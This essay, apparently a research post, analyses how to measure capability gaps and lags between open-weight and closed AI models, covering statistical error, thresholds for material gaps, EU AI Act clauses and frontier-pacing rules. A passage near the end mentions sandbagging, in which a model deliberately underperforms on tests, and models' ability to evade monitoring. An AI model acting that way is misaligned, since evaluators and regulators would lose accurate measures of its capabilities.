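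Repeated answers to one question are related too, and CAISI seems to have overlooked this in its July 2026 results. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% ± 0.8 on OTIS-AIME-2025. The test has 30 problems, so no single run can produce that score, but 207 correct answers out of 210 would. The simple formula for 210 separate questions also gives the published error. CAISI therefore appears to have pooled seven runs and counted every answer as a separate question. Miller warns against this because it makes the error too small for a claim about such problems in general.

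The effect may be larger on ExploitBench, where a model can earn up to 16 flags on each of 41 software flaws. The errors CAISI gives for all four models are what 1,968 independent results (three runs of 656 flags) would produce. But flags on the same flaw are not independent, because a model that gets far into one exploit earns several together. If models always earned either all of a flaw's flags or none, GLM-5.2's error would be 6.4 points instead of 0.9. The right figure is probably between the two. Mythos Preview's 35.8-point lead would be significant even in the all-or-nothing case, but the 16.7-point lead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 would not be, unless pairing narrowed the interval.

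On small tests, the simple formula also understates the uncertainty of near-perfect scores. CAISI lists GPT-5.5 at 100.0 ± 0.0 on OTIS-AIME-2025. The margin is zero because p(1 − p) is zero when p is 1. But a model that would miss nearly one such problem in ten still has about a 5% chance of getting 30 new ones right.

Agent tests are often small because each task is expensive to build and run. Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, has fewer than 100 tasks. By Wang's rule of thumb, the smallest detectable difference on 100 tasks is about 14 points for models that solve half of them. Once several models succeed on some of the tasks, Wang rejects some people's argument that a small test can still compare them because nobody solves a very hard task by luck. Wang accepts that argument for something like a famous open problem, where one success is enough.

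Published error bars are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If so, the true standard errors are roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported.

### Computing infrastructure

Giving an agent a more powerful machine can also raise its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same agent software and tasks under six settings, from strict limits on memory and processing power to no limits. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with strict ones.

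Crashes explain part of this. Under the strict limits, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, compared with 0.5% when the limits were off. Raising the limits to three times the recommended level prevented most of the crashes but barely changed the score, since the model would have failed most of those tasks anyway. Beyond that level, extra resources helped the model solve more tasks. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of software packages, which works on a machine with plenty of memory but fails on one with little. Other models write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory. The choice of machine can therefore favour one model's approach over another's.

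Increasing memory fivefold had a smaller effect on SWE-bench, raising scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points on agent tests unless the setups are documented and matched. More runs on the same machine reduce the error from random variation in the answers, but not the error from the machine's setup. That setup error adds to the statistical error, as do differences in agent software and token budgets.

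Infrastructure can also change which tasks count toward a score. OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-Bench Verified's 500 problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, according to Epoch AI. A model that solved 334 of the 477 would score 70%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

### False alarms across many tests

Each comparison at the 5% level has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference between two equally good models. Over nine independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

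1 − 0.95⁹ = 37%

Comparing every pair of five models on nine tests requires 90 comparisons, and four or five of them would probably look significant even if all the models were equal.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With nine tests, a lead has to exceed 2.77 standard errors instead of 1.96. Holm's method is less strict: it tests the strongest result against a ninth of 5%, the next against an eighth, and so on until one fails. Software such as *evalci* (2026) now offers such corrections for tables of many models and benchmarks.

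Whether an analyst needs to correct for multiple comparisons depends on the rule for combining tests. A network defender who counts a large gap on any relevant test as material needs the correction, because every added test is another chance of a false alarm. A rule that requires a large gap on every test is instead likely to miss real gaps. If each of nine independent tests has an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, all nine will detect it only 13% of the time. An analyst who chooses a single average in advance makes one comparison and needs no correction.

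### The luck of the leader

The top-ranked model on a benchmark is usually good, but luck has usually raised its score too, so the score overestimates its average performance. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose ten closed models would all average 75% on a test, and their scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues found. If each model takes the test once, the best score will average about 77.3%.

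This distorts any comparison of frontiers, because a frontier is by definition a best score. Suppose three open-weight models also average 75%. Their best score will be about 76.3%, so the closed frontier will appear a point ahead only because more closed models were tested. A lucky record then stays on the frontier until another model beats it. A developer who runs one model ten times and publishes the best result gains the same 2.3 points.

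The remedy is to test the leading models again, using the first scores only to choose which models represent each side and the new scores to measure the gap.

### Why overlapping intervals do not show equality

The difference between two models can be real even when their intervals overlap, though readers often take overlap to mean that the models are level. In the 500-task example, the 95% intervals are 77.6–84.4% and 70.2–77.8%, which overlap slightly, but the paired lead is more than four standard errors, too large to put down to chance. Each interval describes the uncertainty in one score, and part of that uncertainty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

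Error bars that extend only one standard error can also mislead, because two of them can be clearly separate when the difference between the scores isn't significant. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 uses such bars on its charts of individual benchmarks, but its chart of overall capability shows 95% intervals.

The problem is greater for a fitted index such as the ECI, because the scale is also uncertain. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 at 158.2 (interval 155.4 to 165.8) and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 (interval 148.4 to 159.3), so the intervals overlap by nearly four points. The average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 is estimated more precisely, at 8 points with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

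No simple formula gives the error of a difference on such an index, so Epoch AI uses a method called the bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study by redrawing its data. A paired bootstrap comparison of two models works like this:

1. Draw benchmark scores at random from the full set, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new set is as large as the original. Some scores appear several times and others not at all.
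2. Fit the index again to the new set, so that every model gets a new value.
3. Subtract one model's new value from the other's.
4. Repeat this many times, and take the range that holds the middle 90% of the differences.

Some redrawn sets stretch the top of the scale and raise both models' scores together, which widens each model's own interval but affects the difference much less. Epoch AI also uses the paired values to decide when an open model has matched an earlier closed one. The bootstrap can't reveal an error that all the scores share. If one side's developers always tested on better machines, nearly every redrawn set would include the same advantage.

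### Three possible findings

When a test finds no significant difference, the difference may be tiny or the test may be too small to detect it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None of the claims came with a limit, set in advance, on how large a difference would still count as equivalent, so nobody could test them against their own standard.

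Equivalence testing starts from such a margin, which for a capability gap is the threshold itself. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a lead as large as the margin and one to rule out a deficit as large. This comes to the same thing as checking whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. For a definition of a material gap, there are then three possible findings:

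- There is a material gap if the whole interval lies above the threshold.
- There is no material gap if the whole interval lies within the threshold on both sides of zero.
- Otherwise there is not enough data.

In the 500-task example, the paired 90% interval for the lead runs from 4.2 to 9.8 points. The gap is therefore material if the threshold is 3 points and not material if it is 10. A threshold of 5 falls inside the interval, so the data can't determine whether the gap is material. Without pairing, the interval runs from 2.7 to 11.3 points and contains all three thresholds, so the data can't determine the answer for any of them.

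*NOLLI* (2026), which tests models on the same kinds of puzzles in English and Korean, found statistically significant differences between the languages for four models. It still treated the two versions as practically equivalent because none of these differences exceeded 4.8 points, well within its 10-point margin.

The analyst has to set the margin before seeing the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calculates its margins from the data afterwards, and rightly describes them only as the effect sizes it can rule out. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) fixed a margin of 5 points for all 28 pairs of eight high-scoring models, and repeated the tests at 3 and 7 points to see how much the findings depended on the margin.

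Showing that two models are level takes many questions. Singh calculates the number from how often the models disagree, assuming that they are actually equally good. If they disagree on 15% of questions, as in the example, then by his formula an analyst needs about 1,030 questions to show that they are level to within 3 points, and 2,320 to show it to within 2. With 198 questions, an analyst could usually confirm this only to within 6.8 points.

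CAISI's July results for GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 produce all three findings at a threshold of 5 points. The intervals below are unpaired and use CAISI's published standard errors.

| Test | GPT-5.5's lead | 90% interval | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | 36.3 points | 27.8 to 44.8 | Material gap |
| GPQA Diamond | 4.1 points | 0.0 to 8.2 | Not enough data |
| PUMaC 2024 | 0.9 points | −2.2 to 4.0 | No material gap |

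The PUMaC result is less certain than it looks. The scores and errors on that test are consistent with four pooled runs of its 55 problems, so the true errors could be up to twice as large. If they were twice as large, the interval would run from −5.4 to 7.2, and the finding would change to "not enough data".

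## How large a difference must be to matter

Whether the threshold should be 3, 5 or 10 points depends on what somebody would do differently because of a gap that size. Better testing can narrow the interval around a measured gap, but it can't show where the threshold should be.

Suppose a company will use an AI agent for a 20-step job only if the agent finishes the job at least half the time. If the steps are independent and one mistake ruins the job, an agent that gets each step right with probability p finishes the job with probability p^20.

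| Agent A, success per step | Agent B, success per step | Jobs A finishes | Jobs B finishes | Which can the company use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 12% | 0.1% | Neither |
| 97% | 96% | 54% | 44% | Only A |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 82% | Both |

A test of a hundred steps would probably detect the 20-point difference, which doesn't matter to this company. The 1-point difference determines which agent the company buys, but an evaluator would have to test each agent on about 5,300 steps to detect it reliably.

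There are at least five ways to choose a threshold, and they suit different decisions.

### Comparing the gap with a familiar improvement

An analyst can measure the difference between two models that readers have used and call any gap at least that large material. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 ECI points in early 2026, and describes this as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models score 150.0 and 158.2, so a threshold based on them would be 8.2 points. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, or 6.6 points below GPT-5.5, so it is not materially behind by that threshold.

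The verdict depends on which improvement the analyst picks. Epoch AI's scores give these steps, among others:

| Step | Change in ECI |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | −0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | +2.1 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | +4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | +5.4 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | +8.2 |
| GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 | +9.1 |

If the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 sets the threshold, Kimi K2.6 is materially behind after all.

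A familiar improvement can also matter more to some users than to others. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5 overall, and that GPT-5.5 beat V4 Pro by 39 points on a hacking test but scored the same on one of the mathematics tests. If V4 Pro is a fair stand-in for GPT-5, the step to GPT-5.5 was large for a hacker and imperceptible for someone who wanted help with competition problems. Comparing a gap to a familiar step helps readers picture its size, but somebody still has to show that the step mattered.

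### Response time

A lag is material to defenders if it gives them enough time to do something useful. To apply this test, an analyst picks a response, estimates how long it takes, and compares that with the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting it. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures the lag given in its title. If a company needs one month to update its exposed servers and nine months to replace an old payment system, a six-month lag is material for the servers because the company can update them in time, but it is too short for replacing the payment system.

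Some responses take days. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave an open-weight model security fixes that Firefox's maker had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks in under two days, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Firefox and Chrome ship updates every week. If a fix waits a full week for the next update, an attacker who needs two days has five days left to use the attack.

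If a browser is updated weekly, a model has seven days to develop an attack. Models that need six and eight days differ by only two days, but only the faster one is dangerous. Models that need 10 and 20 days are both too late. If the browser's maker switched to daily updates, the limit would fall to one day, and an attack that took two days to develop would fail while one that took 12 hours would still work. A threshold based on response time therefore needs revising whenever defenders get faster.

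Early access can give defenders more time than the lag between public releases suggests. Ament and colleagues mention two programmes, Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, that let defenders use frontier models early to find and fix flaws. If defenders get a model two months before its release, and an open-weight model matches it six months after that release, the defenders have eight months.

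The leading developer can also use its lead to respond itself, for example by slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text.) According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Amodei considers six weeks a lot because only a few months usually separate the American companies, and their lead over China seldom exceeds a year. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over a rival, but only about 15% of a nine-month lead over China.

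In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks of AI very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He and Amodei could agree on the size of the lead and still disagree on whether it is material, because they want to use it for different things.

The main weakness of this method is that it measures past lags, while a defender has to plan for how long open models will take to match the newest closed one.

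### Absolute levels

For some decisions, the leader's score is irrelevant. A hospital worried about ransomware needs to know whether publicly downloadable models can break into its network, whether or not a closed model could do so more easily. For these decisions, an evaluator can set an absolute threshold, which specifies a task, a success rate and a budget, and test only the follower against it.

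The level needs careful wording because an average number of steps doesn't show whether a model ever completes an attack. In the 32-step simulated network attack, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and the best American models 28.5. Suppose the attacker gains nothing until the last step. A model could average 17 by finishing half of its attempts and stopping at step 2 in the others, while another could average 28.5 by always getting stuck at step 28 or 29. Only the first would be dangerous, despite its lower average. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can carry out the attack should report how often it finishes.

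Developers and regulators already use absolute levels to manage risk. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to define risk tiers and describe the protections each tier requires. Amodei's legislative proposals include blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

An absolute level is hard to set. Few people can say which score on a hacking test shows that a system could carry out a real break-in, and a system that fails a task at $100 an attempt may succeed at $1,000. Also, once both sides can do a task, the test no longer distinguishes them, even if the leader is close to doing something much more dangerous.

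### The cost of being wrong

An analyst who is unsure whether a gap exceeds the threshold can weigh the two possible mistakes. A false alarm means acting on a gap that isn't material, at a cost of c_false. A miss means ignoring a gap that is, at a cost of c_miss. If p is the probability that the gap is material, acting costs (1 − p) × c_false on average and doing nothing costs p × c_miss. Acting is cheaper when

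p > c_false / (c_false + c_miss)

Suppose a government can spend $1 million to strengthen hospital networks before attackers can download a model as good as the newest closed one. It believes the money would be wasted unless the closed model leads by at least 8 points on a hacking test. If the lead is that large and the government does nothing, the hospitals lose $4 million more than the programme would have cost. The government should act if the probability of a material gap, meaning a lead of at least 8 points, exceeds 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%.

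This rule can justify acting on a gap that looks too small. If the measured lead is 7 points with a standard error of 1.7, as in the paired example with 500 tasks, and the government knows nothing else about the two models, the probability that the true lead is at least 8 points is about 28%. Under the rule, that is high enough for the government to pay for the programme, even though its best estimate is below the 8-point threshold. If a false alarm cost four times as much as a miss, the government would need a probability of at least 80%, and the same evidence would justify paying only if the threshold were about 5.5 points or lower.

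The formula determines how sure the government should be, but the 8-point figure has to be chosen separately. The estimates of harm from misses and false alarms are also guesses, and changing them can change the answer considerably. If a miss were nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the required probability would fall to 10%. A probability calculated from a standard error also accounts only for chance variation in the test results, not for the possibility that the test measures the wrong skill. Still, people who disagree about whether a gap matters can use the formula to find out whether they disagree about the evidence or about the harm from each kind of error.

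### Margins fixed in advance

Medical researchers judge whether a small improvement in a symptom score matters by comparing it with the minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients notice and value. One way to estimate this difference is to average the change in score among patients who say they feel a little better. AI evaluators could similarly have programmers work with pairs of models without knowing the models' names. The margin would be the smallest score difference at which most programmers want to switch to the higher-scoring model.

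Medicine also uses non-inferiority margins to judge new treatments that are cheaper or safer than the old one but may work slightly less well. The margin is the largest loss of effectiveness that the researchers will accept, often set at half of the old treatment's advantage over a placebo. A buyer of AI could do the same. GPT-5.5 scores 8.2 ECI points higher than GPT-5. If the buyer would give up half of that improvement for a lower price, an acceptable model must score at least 154.1. Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, which keeps only about a fifth of the improvement, so it falls short on the best estimate.

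Equivalence testing requires the margin to be fixed in advance, but a margin fixed in advance can still be wrong. A margin that suits patients with one disease may not suit patients with another, and a margin found by watching programmers may be useless to a network defender.

Small losses can also accumulate. If each new treatment only has to come within 4 points of the one it replaces, the third replacement can be 12 points worse than the original even though all three passed their tests. Medical statisticians call this biocreep. They can limit it by comparing every new treatment with the same trusted one.

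An analyst can combine several of these methods. An absolute level or a response time is the best basis for the size of the threshold, because each is tied to real-world events. The consequences of error then determine how much certainty to require. The analyst should write down the threshold and the required certainty before testing, and use familiar improvements mainly to explain the result.

### Thresholds in European law

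Read literally, the "match or exceed" wording in the EU's AI Act sets the threshold at zero, because a model slightly below the frontier does neither. A regulator would probably allow some margin, and a few benchmark points could decide which companies the law covers.

The ECI can show how much the choice of margin matters, though it is not the legal test. By 23 April 2026, the best publicly released models from five developers scored 159.4 (OpenAI), 156.6 (Google), 156.2 (Anthropic), 155.1 (Meta) and 151.6 (Moonshot).

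| Distance behind the leader that still counts as a match | Developers covered |
|---|---|
| 0 points | OpenAI |
| 3 points | OpenAI and Google |
| 4 points | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic |
| 5 points | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta |
| 8 points | All five |

Google and Anthropic are less than half a point apart on the index, which is far too noisy to justify treating them differently. The Act's presumption based on training compute avoids most of these arguments, but its threshold of 10^25 operations raises other problems.

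The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models comes closer to a usable test. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) requires the new model to score no higher than a safe reference model on all relevant "light-weight benchmarks", within a "negligible" margin that it doesn't quantify. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference between the models that could materially increase the risk.

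The word "all" means that a new model must meet the condition on every test, which is hard for a model that is only as capable as the reference. Suppose the two models are equally good and take ten independent tests. Luck alone will put the new model ahead on about half of them. Without a margin, the chance that it scores higher on none of the ten is about 1 in 1,000. With a margin of two standard errors of the difference on each test, the chance that it stays within the margin on all ten is 79%. Whether the exemption helps models that are level with the reference therefore depends largely on the margin, which is unspecified.

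Another clause requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, including measurement error. A developer who followed this would have to show that the new model isn't better by more than the negligible margin, which noise makes harder. If "negligible" meant 1 point, and two equally good models disagreed on 15% of questions, the test would need about 9,300 questions by Singh's formula. Few quick benchmarks are that long. The exemption will be easiest to use for models clearly weaker than the reference, such as small versions of existing ones.

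The Code is stricter about the reference model than about the margin. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published or have passed the full risk assessment. The developer must also know the model well, which the Code assumes for the developer's own models. For another company's model, the developer must have access to everything a full assessment would need, including the parameters. A developer therefore usually can't claim the exemption based on a rival's closed model that is just as capable.

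These conditions also seem to prevent biocreep. A model that used the exemption to skip part of the assessment has not completed the full process, so it shouldn't be able to serve as the reference for the next model. If a reference loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the skipped work.

### Release decisions and developers' own rules

A developer about to publish a model's weights can compare the model with those people can already download. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, eleven days after Alibaba released a version of Qwen3, also an open-weight model. On Epoch AI's later estimates, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and the Qwen3 model 145.8, so OpenAI's release did not advance the open-weight frontier in general capability. That would be a reasonable but incomplete argument for publishing, because a model can trail on a general index and still lead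 in a dangerous field such as biology. The Qwen3 model also has about twice as many parameters, so gpt-oss-120b may have brought a similar capability to people with less computing power.

Companies' rules about their own lead tend to be vaguer. Anthropic has pledged to delay development, but the pledge lapses if the company no longer has "a significant lead", and the policy gives no number for this. The company has an interest in where the threshold is set, because a higher one would release it from the pledge sooner.

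*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal speed limit on using AI to improve AI. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. The passage doesn't define "significantly" or specify what the new model must be more capable than. It could be the company's previous model, the company's last model that was subject to the wait, or the best model from any company.

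OpenAI's releases show how much this matters. From August 2025 to April 2026, its main models scored as follows on the ECI:

| Model | ECI | Change from the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.7 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.7 | +4.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.1 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.2 | +2.1 |

If "significantly greater" meant 5 points above the previous model, none of these models would have had to wait, even though their gains added up to 8.2 points. If it meant 5 points above the last model that had waited, with GPT-5 as the first baseline, GPT-5.3 Codex would have had to wait.

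Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment, with different wording. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the commitment as applying to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". That suggests a threshold of zero but leaves open whose frontier counts. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored about a point higher than Anthropic's previous best public model and 1.5 points lower than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released the month before. A model in that position would have to wait only if the frontier meant Anthropic's own rather than the whole industry's.

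The estimated effect of a waiting period also depends on how large an improvement must be to trigger it. Lifland calculates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. He generously assumes that the waiting rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. A rule that let small improvements through would presumably delay it less.

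### How thresholds age

As a benchmark saturates, a fixed threshold can become impossible to reach. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, so under a threshold of 11 points no future model could be materially ahead of it on that test. On a scale without a maximum, a fixed threshold can become too easy to reach. A two-hour difference in METR's time horizons was very large when GPT-5's horizon was just over two hours, but it means little between models with horizons of 16 and 18 hours.

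Thresholds based on training compute become less accurate over time because developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute. Epoch AI's estimates, some of them speculative, show that the 10^25 FLOP threshold is now a poor guide to which models are more capable.

| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | ECI | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 | Yes |
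| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 | No |

The AI Act's compute threshold covers GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5, which scores 22 points higher. Kimi K2.5 scores about as high as Grok 4 with roughly a hundredth of the compute. Such a model could still meet the Act's definition, but it falls outside the presumption that makes the definition easy to apply.

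Raising the threshold as models improve would have made this worse. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including those that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 operations to train, and often far less. A regulator who had raised the threshold to 10^26, expecting the best models to need ever more compute, would have missed most of these models.

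A newer proposal uses pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Researchers often express it as "perplexity". In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues for using it to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. He suggests that companies agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

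Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives his figures. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Loss was a better guide to capability when most of a model's capability came from pretraining, so a limit based on it would have become less useful as soon as companies put more effort into reinforcement learning.

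### How developers can game a threshold

Kaplan also warns that a developer could stay under the limit by changing its training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone might also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models behaving in ways nobody intended. He recommends tracking three more things alongside loss: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Manipulating all four at once would be harder, but a rule with four measures also needs a way to combine them.

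Developers can also manipulate the size of their steps. Under a rule that ignores improvements of less than 5 points over the previous model, a company can release a series of 4-point improvements and never trigger it. A threshold of zero instead encourages large steps. Häggström assumes six more generations of models, each with Anthropic's 14-day wait, and gets 84 days of delay, which he considers hopelessly inadequate. If a company combined those six generations into one step, it would wait only 14 days. The step would also be harder to assess, because evaluators would see fewer intermediate models. Comparing each model with the last one that triggered the rule removes the benefit of small steps, but it doesn't discourage large ones.

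A developer can make a new model look no more capable than an old one by putting little effort into testing the new one. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* tries to prevent this by requiring state-of-the-art methods for drawing out what a model can do, including suitable agent software and extra training. Developers must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. These rules help only if the old model is tested no more favourably than the new one. The choice of agent software can change scores on SWE-Bench Verified by more than ten percent, so testing the old model with better software could hide a real improvement.

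A rule is harder to game if an outside evaluator runs both models under the same conditions and chooses some of the tests after the developer has finished training. If the threshold also expires after a year unless someone justifies it again, a number chosen for one generation of models won't be applied to the next by default.

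## Turning a gap in score into a lag in months

People often describe a capability gap in months instead of points. Most readers understand a lag of eight months more easily than a gap of 8 points on the ECI. Defenders can also compare a lag directly with the time they need to respond.

A lag in months also doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, provided the analyst matches one model with another. To find how long ago closed models reached an open model's score, the analyst needs to know only which models scored higher, not by how much. Adding 100 to every score or converting percentages to log-odds keeps the models in the same order, so the lag stays the same. Methods that convert points into months at an average rate, however, still depend on the scale.

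### Matching one model with another

Matching models by score is hard because the frontier moves in steps and can stay at nearly the same level for months. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.60 in Epoch AI's May 2026 table, and three closed models are plausible matches for it.

| Closed model | Released | ECI | Time before Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 8.4 months |
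| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.21 | 6.4 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 | 5.0 months |

K2.6's lag was 5.0 months, measured from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model in the table to pass its score. If Moonshot had released K2.6 on 17 November 2025, it would have been the highest-scoring model on this index. Measuring from GPT-5, the best-known of the three, would give a lag of more than eight months, even though GPT-5 did not pass K2.6's score.

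The steps can also turn a tiny difference in score into a large difference in time. If K2.6 had scored 149.9, GPT-5 would have been the first closed model to reach its level, and the lag would have been 8.4 months. If it had scored 150.3, the lag would have been 5.0 months. Those scores differ by only 0.4 points, while the confidence interval for K2.6's score is almost 11 points wide.

### How sure the match must be

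Epoch AI allows for this uncertainty and averages the lag over many days. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it follows these steps:

1. Take the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far.
2. Compare it with each model that had previously held the record, using paired bootstrap samples.
3. Find the last date on which the record holder was not significantly better than the open model. The open model passes this test if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples.
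4. Count the days since that date.

The average lag is four months. If the open model's best estimate must be higher than the record holder's, the average rises to six months.

Winning 5% of the samples is a lenient requirement. Suppose, using invented percentages, that K2.6 outscored Gemini 3 Pro in 20% of the samples, GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) in 10%, and GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February 2026) in 3%. K2.6 would then count as level with the frontier until early February, and its lag on the day of release would be 2.4 months instead of 5.0.

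The 5% rule gives open models the benefit of the doubt, so noisier data tends to shorten the measured lag. With fewer benchmark results, the bootstrap samples would vary more, and an open model would more easily outscore a later, better closed model in 5% of them. The four-month figure is therefore roughly the shortest lag that the data can't rule out. Six months is the better estimate of the actual lag.

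In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at three months, but it calculated the average differently. Across the range of scores that both groups had reached, it measured how long the open frontier took to match the closed one at each level, then averaged over levels instead of days. The unrounded result was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The later estimate of four months is well inside that interval, so the two figures are only weak evidence that open models fell further behind.

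Under the October method, a model could also count as having caught up if it scored slightly lower. DeepSeek-V2 counted as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. In the May 2026 table, the first open-weight model to score higher than the original GPT-4 is Llama 3.1-405B, which came out more than 16 months after GPT-4.

### Dividing by the rate of progress

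A quicker method is to divide the gap by the speed at which the frontier is rising:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points / points gained per year

Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the average gap of 8 points in early 2026 corresponds to a lag of about seven months (12 × 8 / 14).

This method needs no history of individual models, but the resulting lag can jump when a new model is released, just as a gap in score can. When K2.6 came out, the best closed model, GPT-5.4 Pro, led it by 6.1 points, which is 5.3 months at that rate. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the lag rose to 6.6 months.

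The result is also sensitive to revisions of the index. By September 2026, Epoch AI had refitted the ECI with more data. K2.6's score fell from 151.60 to 151.00, while GPT-5.5 Pro's rose from 159.35 to 161.71.

| Lag of Kimi K2.6 | May scores | September scores |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, on 20 April | 5.0 months | 5.0 months |
| Dividing by 14 points a year, on 20 April | 5.3 months | 6.5 months |
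| Dividing by 14 points a year, on 23 April | 6.6 months | 9.2 months |

With a nine-month threshold, the revision alone would have put K2.6 materially behind. Matching gave the same result before and after the revision because Gemini 3 Pro was still the first closed model to score higher than K2.6.

### Fitted trend lines

Analysts can also draw a straight line through the scores of the leading group's best models and find the date when the line reached the trailing model's score. CAISI uses this method to compare American and Chinese models. Epoch AI's line through record-setting models reaches K2.6's revised score at the end of August 2025, which puts K2.6 about 7.6 months behind.

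But no closed model scored 151 in August 2025. The line passes through the middle of the record-setting scores, and it keeps rising between releases while the actual frontier stays flat. On 17 November 2025, the day before Gemini 3 Pro came out, the line was at 154.0, but the best available model, GPT-5 Pro, scored 150.3. The line had reached 150.3 in mid-August, so by this method the best model in the world was three months behind the frontier. A model can also be ahead of the line. OpenAI's o1 was about six weeks ahead when it came out in December 2024.

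Measuring both sides against the line is fairer. On 20 April 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro was about 1.2 months behind it. Subtracting that from K2.6's 7.6 months leaves 6.4, close to the 6.5 months found by dividing the gap by the rate. One early or late release barely moves the line, but the lag no longer refers to a date when anyone could use a closed model of that quality. If the threshold for a material lag is six months, K2.6 is materially behind when measured against the line but not when measured by matching.

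### A clock for each score

An analyst can measure the lag on each benchmark separately instead of using an index. For each score threshold, the lag is the time from when the first closed model passes it to when the first open model does. A 2026 forum study did this for 17 benchmarks and collected about 110 lags. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones.

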